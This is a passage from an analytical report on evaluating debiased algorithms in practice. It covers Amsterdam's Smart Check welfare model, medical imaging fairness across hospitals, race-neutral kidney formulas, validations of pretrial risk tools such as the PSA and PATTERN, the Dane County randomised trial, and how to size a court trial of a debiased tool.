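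Court records can show how well the tool predicts rearrest among released defendants in each group. To extend this finding to all defendants, the county needs bounds, a comparison of judges, or an explicit assumption about the people it detained. A claim about crimes rather than arrests also requires evidence of how often police catch offenders in each group and for each type of offence. The county might report, for example, that the gap in false positive rates fell from 12 points to 3 among released defendants, and that the gap would stay below 5 points for all defendants unless more than 80% of the flagged detainees would have been rearrested.

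If a debiased tool persuades judges to release people they used to detain, a county may most need evidence about those people. That evidence is also the weakest, because the old records contain few outcomes for anyone like them.

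## What happened when a debiased welfare model was deployed

Few public bodies have debiased a model, used it on real applicants and let outsiders check the results. Amsterdam did all three with Smart Check, a classifier the city began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical findings. The joint article, available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), adds interviews with officials and critics.

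City officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### The model and its training data

An investigation can be a serious burden. City staff may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes, and applicants may wait longer for money they need. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people than its caseworkers did and to be right more often.

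The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description in the Algorithm Register, an employee then checked each flag before anyone began a full investigation.

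The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The training data covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, so they had the selective labels problem from the previous section. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

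### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam tried to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group:

false positive share = false positives / N = FPR × (1 − p)

where p is again the base rate, here the share of applications that deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
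|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (100% minus precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the false positive share because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

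The false positive share, which the city chose, is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an evaluator needs to investigate only the flagged applications. The rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

However, equal false positive shares do not protect honest applicants equally. The figures in the table imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant.

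### From the first test to the live pilot

In a pre-pilot test, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model.

The test showed a strong bias against applicants with a migration background, so the city reweighted the training records by Western or non-Western nationality, much as Kamiran and Calders proposed. The city did not try to correct any other disparity.

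| Stage | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western nearly twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Before the pilot, debiasing seemed to have worked. According to the public Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

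Reweighting, however, substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The gap grew because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often, and removing some of the wrong ones made them more reliable still. Such a trade-off is not mathematically guaranteed, although Lighthouse Reports says it is. A tool that flagged 40% of each group, with 62.5% precision in both, would have equal false positive shares of 15% and no gap in the false discovery rate. With the base rates above, it would catch 53% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 42% of the non-Dutch ones.

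The model was already more likely to flag full-time parents without errors than other applicants without errors, and reweighting by nationality also widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, reversing the earlier disparities. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

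The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch applicants.

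The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot more favourably. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot was poorly designed to show which account of performance is right. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

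### Why the disparities may have reversed

The bias may have reversed because the applicants had changed. The city seems to have checked the reweighted model on applications from 2021 and 2022, then used it in 2023. Reweighting may also have overcorrected if the training records exaggerated the difference between nationalities. Overcorrection does not easily explain why the gap between men and women reversed too, since the city never reweighted by sex.

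The threshold was probably too low. If the features of people with and without errors stay the same while the base rate changes, then

true odds = odds implied by the score × (live base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27. If half the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of live ones did, the true odds would be 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The 7% is only a rough guide because it is the share of cases that caseworkers flagged, not the share with errors. Even so, a cut-off that looked reasonable in training could flag far too many people in use.

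Lighthouse Reports says that the city could easily have raised the threshold, and treats the reversed bias as a separate puzzle. The two may be connected, because changing the threshold changes which applicants are near it. Without individual scores, it is impossible to tell whether a higher threshold would have narrowed the gap.

Subjective labels could also have contributed. A false positive in the pilot was a flagged application that a city employee judged to need no investigation. If staff found fault more readily with applications from men and non-Dutch people, women and Dutch applicants would appear to be wrongly flagged more often, whoever had flagged them. This fits both the pilot and the caseworkers' results, but not the pre-pilot test, in which staff also made the judgements and the bias went the other way.

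Finally, some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 percentage points, which includes zero. If the rates had been 27% and 33%, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, making chance a much weaker explanation.

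The available data cannot separate these causes because several things changed at once between the test and the pilot. The analysis also used totals for each group at a single threshold, so nobody could recalculate the gaps at another threshold or compare applicants with similar features. The city could have learned more by having several investigators independently judge a random sample of pilot applications, including unflagged ones, without seeing the model's decision.

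### Limits of the audit

European data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent code to city officials, who ran it and returned the totals. The results therefore depend on the city's honesty and competence. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and they largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

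A bigger concern is that the city could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall conclusions stayed the same, but small differences between groups deserve little weight.

The totals covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they do not measure how the model treated combined groups such as migrant women. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave such groups worse off.

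### Why parity does not carry over

Distribution shift is a difference between the population on which developers built or tested a model and the one on which people use it. The mix of applicants may change, or the same kind of applicant may become more or less likely to make an error. Either can upset parity, because a group's false positive share is

sum over applicant types x: P(x | group) × flag(x) × P(no error | x, group)

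where flag(x) is 1 if the tool flags that type and 0 otherwise. The developers control only flag(x). Debiasing chooses a rule that makes the sums equal for one population, and the same rule can give unequal sums for another.

Suppose a tool flags every applicant with two registered addresses. In the test data, 30% of applicants in each group have two addresses and half of their applications contain errors, so the false positive share is 15% in both groups.

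| Change after the test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% |
| 40% of group A now have two addresses | 20% | 15% |
| Only 30% of group A's applications with two addresses now contain errors | 21% | 15% |

A model can lose parity during such a shift while keeping most of its accuracy. Parity requires the two groups' rates to be close, so a change of a few percentage points in one group's rate can create or reverse a gap while barely affecting overall accuracy.

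### Debiased models at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. Some models used ordinary training, while others used methods such as resampling, group DRO and adversarial debiasing. The researchers tested every model on new Boston images and then on images from other sources, including hospitals in California, Spain and Vietnam.

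In Boston, debiasing often worked well. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart missed cases at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while ranking patients about as well overall. But the fairer models were sometimes worse in other ways. Among models that identified X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

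Performance carried over to the other sources fairly reliably, but fairness did not. The researchers measured how strongly a model's fairness in Boston correlated with its fairness elsewhere, for each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping:

| Correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Positive and at least 0.5 | 8 |

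The correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when groups were defined by age, so fairness in Boston was an excellent guide. For collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether a model's fairness in the original data will carry over unless it tests the model on its own patients.

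Yang and colleagues also tested an ordinary model trained in California to identify X-rays with no disease. In California, it wrongly classed ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

If a hospital cannot test candidate models on its own data, picking the one with the smallest fairness gap on data from the site where it was developed may be a poor strategy. Models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps at other sites on average, and adversarial training did best among the methods. This is useful advice, but the p-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the evidence, because the comparison covered only 42 settings and the tests evidently treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations.

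Testing locally can be difficult because expert labels are expensive. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that a new hospital will usually lack these labels when it needs to know whether a model is still fair.

Most clinical research on debiasing stops well short of deployment. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. About 85% reported that debiasing had worked, but each study used its own definition of success, and none tested its method in a real clinical setting. The reviewers suspect that failures often go unpublished. Smart Check would have been a success by the standards of most of these studies, because its problems emerged only after the tests on past data.

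More recent work on fetal ultrasound has the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only 11 had compared performance across groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points. None of the 78 had tested a remedy on new patients under a plan fixed in advance.

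### Removing race from kidney medicine

A growing number of medical specialties have stopped using race in clinical tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF. In kidney medicine, researchers have measured what happened to patients afterwards.

Doctors use a formula called eGFR to estimate kidney function. The old version raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). This could hide severe disease and delay a transplant. In 2021, national guidelines dropped race from the formula. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets transplant policy, later required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost because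 of the old version.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates to see what restoring that time achieved. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 people gained a median of 1.7 years. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and looks for a jump when a policy begins:

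| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in transplants per 1,000 listings | 5.3 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Change per month afterwards | −0.10 | −0.10 |

This is better evidence than a smaller gap on a benchmark, because it concerns whether people got kidneys. The later decline was the same in both groups, so it does not suggest that the policy's effect wore off. But the policy was not randomised, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Khazanchi also cautioned that other candidates may have avoided a loss only because more kidneys became available.

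The 5.3 figure measures the effect of restoring waiting time, although Oza's headline credits the removal of race from the formula. A new formula alone would not have given existing candidates back the years they had lost. Some separate evidence on the formula itself comes from OPTN (2024), which reported two years after the change that a larger share of new Black candidates joined the list before starting dialysis.

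At one hospital, only 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for extra waiting time received it, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 104 did not have the required laboratory records available. Khazanchi warned that the policy favours people who had regular access to care, and could worsen inequality between them and patients whose kidneys failed quickly.

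In 2024 the OPTN also removed the donor's race from the index it uses to predict how long a donated kidney will last. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares the years before and after the change. The share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 66.9% to 71.5% for Black donors and from 70.1% to 72.1% for other donors.

Yet the share of Black donors' kidneys that were used fell within all four bands of the index. The new scores had moved many of these kidneys out of the worst band, where surgeons reject most organs, and into better bands. The kidneys that moved were probably weaker than those already in the better bands, which would lower the share used there even as overall use increased. An evaluator who compared only kidneys with similar scores would have concluded that the change had reduced the use of Black donors'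 kidneys.

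## Validation studies and randomised trials in criminal courts

The kidney researchers could count transplants before and after a policy change, but research on risk tools in criminal courts seldom measures the effects of using them. Most of it consists of validation studies, which check whether the scores predict what defendants later do. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, tested whether showing the score to a judge changes outcomes for defendants. None of the studies below compared an original tool with a debiased version in real hearings.

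### What a local validation tests

A local validation checks a tool against the records of the place that uses it. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) explain in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* that a tool that predicts well in one county may fail in another because the counties keep records differently, offer different pretrial services or have different rates of missed hearings. National guidelines recommend repeating the validation about every five years.

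The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC:

AUC = the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it, with ties counting as half

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The verbal labels are hard to compare across studies because researchers use different scales. An AUC of 0.65 counts as "good" in the South Dakota study, "moderate" in a study from Oregon and "fair" in one from New Mexico.

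Comparing AUCs by race shows whether a tool ranks people equally well within each group. It can't show whether the tool overstates one group's risk. If a county added a point to every score in group A, the ranking within group A would stay the same, and so would its AUC, but each score would now correspond to a lower rearrest rate in A than in B. Researchers therefore also fit a regression:

log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

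The variable "group" is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. If b₃ is not zero, an extra point on the scale means a different increase in risk for each group. If b₃ is zero but b₂ is not, the groups differ in risk by the same amount at every score. The score predicts identically in both groups only if b₂ and b₃ are both zero. This is close to the standard Anne Cleary proposed for educational tests in the 1960s. Zottola and colleagues count only b₃ as evidence of bias, so a tool that overstated one group's risk evenly across the scale could pass their test.

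### Three recent studies of the PSA

| | New Mexico | Multnomah County, Oregon | Pennington County, South Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 10,872 | 7,077 | 4,570 |
| Cases or assessments on file | 53,268 | 34,920 | 20,326 |
| AUC, missed court | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| AUC, new arrest | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AUC, violence flag | 0.58 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Missed court, by race | Not tested | Black 0.61, White 0.63, Hispanic 0.64 | Native American 0.48, White 0.64 |
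| New arrest, by race | Not tested | Black 0.63, White 0.65, Hispanic 0.68 | Native American 0.61, White 0.65 |

The New Mexico results are the best of the three. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, found that 90% of people with the lowest missed-court score attended all their hearings, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. But the courts had no record of race or ethnicity for 64.6% of the sample, and the rest included only 78 Black defendants, so the researchers could not test accuracy by race. They still recommend that the state keep using the tool. An earlier study of Bernalillo County, the state's largest PSA site, found no significant racial difference in accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring but does not show whether the same is true in the districts in this sample.

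Jail records were an even bigger obstacle. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the others were handwritten or badly scanned. The researchers dropped four of the six districts from their accuracy tests largely for this reason. A state with such poor records could not tell whether a debiased tool had worked.

Judges in Multnomah County use the scores to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whom to detain. Lovins and Magnuson (2026) conclude in *Evidence to Move Forward* that the tool performs comparably for White, Black and Hispanic people. The AUCs support this as far as ranking goes. The largest racial difference in AUC, 0.05 for new arrests, is smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly 0.06 for groups of this size. However, they did not run the regression test, so their results do not show whether the same score means the same risk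 for each group.

Their study also shows how a warning can correctly identify a higher-risk group and still be of little use. People with the violence flag were rearrested for a violent offence 10.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% of people without it. About nine in ten flagged people had no such arrest, and most of the violent arrests were of people the tool had not flagged. The county had already decided to withhold the flag from judges until it could test it, and these results supported that decision.

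Pennington County has the most worrying result. Native American people make up about 10% of its population and about half of the people in its jail. The share of White defendants who missed court rose from 16% at the lowest score to 47% at the highest, while the share of Native American defendants who did so fell from 57% to 40%. In the regression, the odds ratio for missing court with each extra point on the scale was 0.69 times as large for Native American defendants as for White defendants. The figures imply that each point raises the odds by about 36% for White defendants, which would mean it lowers them by about 6% for Native American defendants.

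Record-keeping may have produced much of this reversal. Staff could enter only one failure per case, whichever came first, so someone who was rearrested and then missed a hearing never counted as missing court. Suppose rearrest came first for half of the Native American people with the highest missed-court score and 17% of those with the lowest, similar to the rates at the two ends of the new-arrest scale. Among the rest, 81% of the high scorers and 68% of the low scorers would have missed court, and the reversal would disappear. This explanation is plausible because the two scales share several factors, but testing it requires dates that the county did not supply.

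The same rule undermines the study's more positive headline finding, that about two-thirds of people both came to court and avoided arrest. About 37% missed court and about 37% were rearrested, so if nobody can appear in both categories, only about a quarter had neither outcome recorded.

Zottola and colleagues advise the county to stop using the missed-court score to set release conditions and, if it keeps the score, to use it only to offer voluntary help. This advice is sensible whichever explanation is right, because the county has no good evidence that the score works for the group that makes up 63% of the sample. Their results for new arrests were better. At the same score, rearrest rates for the two groups usually differed by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the slopes did not differ significantly in the regression.

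The three studies fit a wider pattern of inconsistent results. Zottola and colleagues list eight earlier validations that ran the regression test by race. The relationship between score and outcome differed by race in five of them for the missed-court score and in three for the new-arrest score, while the violence flag showed no such difference in any of them. Where accuracy differed, it sometimes favoured White people and sometimes people of colour. Someone could therefore cite one county as evidence that the PSA is racially neutral and another as evidence that it is biased.

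The new-arrest results in all three studies depend on where police make arrests. The studies handle detention differently. Pennington County's sample covers only people released without bail, because the data did not show which defendants in another 2,956 cases had paid bail and been released. Lovins and Magnuson did not list release among their criteria for including a case. The New Mexico researchers meant to exclude people held throughout their cases, but their table lists only 83.4% of the sample as released. If a study counts detained people as successes, a tool that gave them high scores may look less accurate than it is.

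### PATTERN and its new cut-offs

The federal prison tool, PATTERN, predicts reoffending after prison, and its scores affect how soon people can leave. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those who stay in the minimum-risk or low-risk category earn another five, which adds up to about 60 extra days over a year of full participation.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the fourth official check of PATTERN. It followed 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year and found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776, higher than any of the PSA results above. Yet the general scale still overpredicted reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people, who were more likely to return to federal custody or be rearrested at the same score.

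In 2022 officials adopted a rebuilt version of the tool, mainly to correct scoring errors, and it neither worsened nor solved the racial problem. They also changed the cut-offs between risk categories, which reduced the tool's racial impact, according to the review.

Changing the cut-off for everyone is a mild form of post-processing. Suppose a White man and a Black man both score 42, but the White man has a 50% chance of rearrest and the Black man 45%. If officials raise the cut-off for medium risk from 40 to 45, both men move into the lower category and can earn the extra credits. The tool still overstates the Black man's risk relative to the White man's, but the error no longer harms him. Unlike separate cut-offs for each race, a shared cut-off does not require officials to treat people differently by race. However, some people of every race who move into the lower category will reoffend.

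The third idea is to change the label from rearrest to reconviction. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reconviction. This could help if police often arrest Black people on charges that don't lead to conviction. But convictions also depend on prosecutors and plea bargains, so the new label could introduce other distortions. When the review was published, nobody knew when the reconviction data would be ready.

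Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) also revalidated PATTERN in an academic journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. Labrecque and Hester carried out the official review as consultants, so the article is not an independent check.

### The Dane County trial

A validated score can still have no effect on anyone. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in Dane County. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judicial officer, prosecutor and defence lawyer received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. In the other half, they received neither. The officer could impose cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying.

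The recommendations moved decisions modestly in the direction they pointed. These are the results for people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6:

| Decision | PSA available | PSA not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

After two years of follow-up, the researchers found no significant effect on new arrests, violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness. Police rearrested 28% of people in the PSA half and 27% in the other half.

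Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the tool "simply had no effect" is somewhat too strong. The trial seems to have enrolled about 4,700 cases, which would give the difference in rearrest rates a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A large effect on rearrest is therefore unlikely. A change in the gap between two racial groups is harder to measure, because it depends on four rates instead of two. If the groups were the same size, its margin of error would be about 5 points. The trial could easily have missed a modest improvement or deterioration in racial fairness.

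The researchers offer two explanations for the lack of effect, and stress that neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. People there missed court at surprisingly similar rates across the six scores, unlike in New Mexico.

Bail itself also deterred very few people. The researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 were deterrable, fewer than one person in 100 would avoid rearrest as a result, and the same limit would apply to a perfectly accurate tool.

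This explanation does not cover days in jail, which depend directly on whether a person can pay. For jail time, the explanation may be that most of the extra bail was $500 or less and many people paid it quickly, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

The Dane County trial compared using the PSA with not using it. The PSA's designers left race out from the start, and nobody in the county altered the scores to reduce a disparity, so the trial's null result and the absence of harm are not evidence about whether debiasing works or is safe. The trial does show that a score can change decisions without detectably changing what happens to defendants afterwards. To improve those outcomes, a debiased score would also have to do more than change decisions.

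### Comparing decisions when outcomes are missing

The trial also let researchers study whether the PSA helped the judge make fewer mistakes. Selective labels again make this difficult, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomisation gets round much of this problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 hearings:

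| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later rearrested | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 550 | 530 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 330 |

The first row counts one kind of mistake directly, and the tool reduced it by 10. The other kind, needless bail, is hidden in the last row. But because chance decided which hearings went into which half, both halves should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 20 fewer of them received a signature bond with the tool, 20 more must have received needless bail. So

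change in total cost = change in row 1 − c × change in row 2

where c is the cost of needless bail relative to the cost of a signature bond followed by rearrest. With c = 1, the cost changes by −10 + 20 = 10, so the tool caused 10 extra mistakes. Nobody has to know how many mistakes the judge made in total.

In a trial, randomisation makes cases with and without the tool comparable. Researchers can also use the method without randomisation, but they must then assume that the two groups are comparable after adjusting for the recorded facts. Either way, the method assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption may not fully hold in Dane County, because defence lawyers saw the scores. A lawyer who told a client about a high risk score for missing court might have made that client more likely to attend.

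Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. It did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either type of error, and the same was true for White, non-White, male and female defendants separately.

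They then asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. No hearing worked that way, so randomisation cannot give an exact answer. Where the PSA would have allowed a signature bond but the judge imposed bail, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers calculated the best and worst cases for those people, as they had for detained defendants. Even with this uncertainty, the results clearly showed that following the PSA alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For non-White defendants, the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

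The judge did better than the PSA whenever needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by rearrest. Below that ratio, the data could not show which was better, and the PSA did not do better at any value the researchers tried. The comparison was inconclusive at every value for White defendants and for women.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge, overall and in every subgroup, and there was generally no significant difference in missed reoffenders. Llama 3 is old by current standards and had far less information than the judge, who could read the file and hear both lawyers. The result is a reason not to let a language model decide bail from a few recorded facts, but it does not show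 how a current model with the full file would perform.

The best rule the researchers found for making the court's use of the PSA more selective would show the recommendation only when both main scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. It would have lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of the method, ahead of the final analysis. The two studies are also not independent, because D. James Greiner worked on both.

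The other caution is that the method counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been rearrested on a signature bond, even if they would also have been rearrested after paying bail. If only 5% of people are deterrable, most of the bail counted as correct prevents no rearrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a full judgement would compare each person's outcomes under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions.

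### What people do with a score

If the Dane County judge would have disagreed with the PSA in about a third of cases without seeing it, the 5.6-percentage-point rise in agreement implies that seeing it changed roughly one in six of those decisions. A developer who assumes that judges follow every recommendation would therefore overestimate the effect of debiasing about sixfold.

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission assumed that every judge would use the state's risk tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to the tool, notes that an official audit projected its effects on that basis and did not consider how it would interact with judges' discretion. Critics had called the tool racist, and probation officers thought it an unnecessary burden. By the time it came into use in July 2020, judges saw only a small box. It read "Additional Information" for people at low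 or high risk, which prompted judges to order a fuller report, and "NA" for everyone else. Debiasing the underlying score could affect a sentence only if it changed the words in that box and the judge then acted on them.

When judges override a risk score, their decisions can get better or worse. Zottola and colleagues cite research in which overrides reduced accuracy and increased misconduct, and they urge Pennington County to record how often judges override the PSA, for whom and why. In Dane County, however, the judge's departures from the PSA spared people needless bail. Whether or not overrides improve decisions overall, a judge who overrides high scores more often for White defendants could recreate a gap that debiasing had removed.

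One possible remedy is to warn people about bias as they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 members of the public, who decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias when participants had both the recommendation and the chart than when they decided alone.

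The comparison with unaided decisions overstates the chart's effect. The researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations in advance, so some of the improvement could come from following balanced advice. Fairness was only marginally better with the chart than with the same kind of advice alone.

The setting was also far from a parole hearing. Participants were not parole officials, and their decisions had no consequences. The researchers copied each criminal history across Black and White men and women, so every group had the same reoffending rate. This is a good way to isolate prejudice, since any difference in treatment must come from the participant, but it removes the unequal base rates that make fairness difficult in practice. A random number generator produced the bias figures in the charts, so participants never saw a warning about a real model's behaviour. It is too early to rely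 on such warnings, but the experiment justifies trying them with professionals.

### How to test a debiased tool in court

A trial to test whether debiasing helps defendants would need three groups of hearings: one with no tool, one with the original tool and one with the debiased tool. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of debiasing. The trial would also need the group with no tool because a debiased tool could be fairer than the original and still leave defendants worse off than having no tool at all.

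The researchers should choose the debiasing method and the fairness measure in advance. The method should not set thresholds by race, since a court may not be able to use such a method lawfully. Software would calculate both scores for every defendant, and the judge would see at most one.

| Outcome | What the trial can measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Release, bail and days in jail | The full result for everyone | Main test of whether the racial gap narrows |
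| Needless bail | The change between arms, for each race | Shows who gains and who loses |
| Missed hearings and rearrest | The rate in each arm, counting detained people too | Checks that debiasing does not cause harm |

The second row needs careful reading because Ben-Michael and colleagues' method gives the change in each group's false positive share, meaning the share of the group that receives needless bail. Amsterdam chose the same measure. Converting it to a false positive rate requires dividing by the number of people who would have stayed out of trouble, which is unknown from the trial.

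#### Size

Most defendants would get the same recommendation from the original and debiased tools. Suppose debiasing changes the recommendation from bail to release for one in ten people in group A, and judges change their decision in one in six of those cases. The bail rate in group A would fall by only 1.7 percentage points. If that rate starts at around 40%, a trial would need about 12,900 group A hearings in each arm to detect the drop with the usual 80% power.

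Researchers need far fewer hearings if they analyse only the cases in which the two tools disagree, because people whose recommendation stays the same add only noise, as in paired comparisons of predictions. Bail would fall by 17 points where the tools disagree, so about 130 such cases per arm would be enough. Finding them takes about 1,300 hearings from group A in each arm, a tenth of the number needed when every case is analysed.

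The trial would still be too small to detect effects on rearrest. If 5% of defendants are deterrable, a 17-point change in bail alters the rearrest rate among disputed cases by less than one point, and detecting that would take tens of thousands of such cases. The trial should instead set a limit in advance, such as a 3-point rise in the rearrest rate across all hearings, and check whether the data rule out a larger rise.

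#### Spillovers between cases

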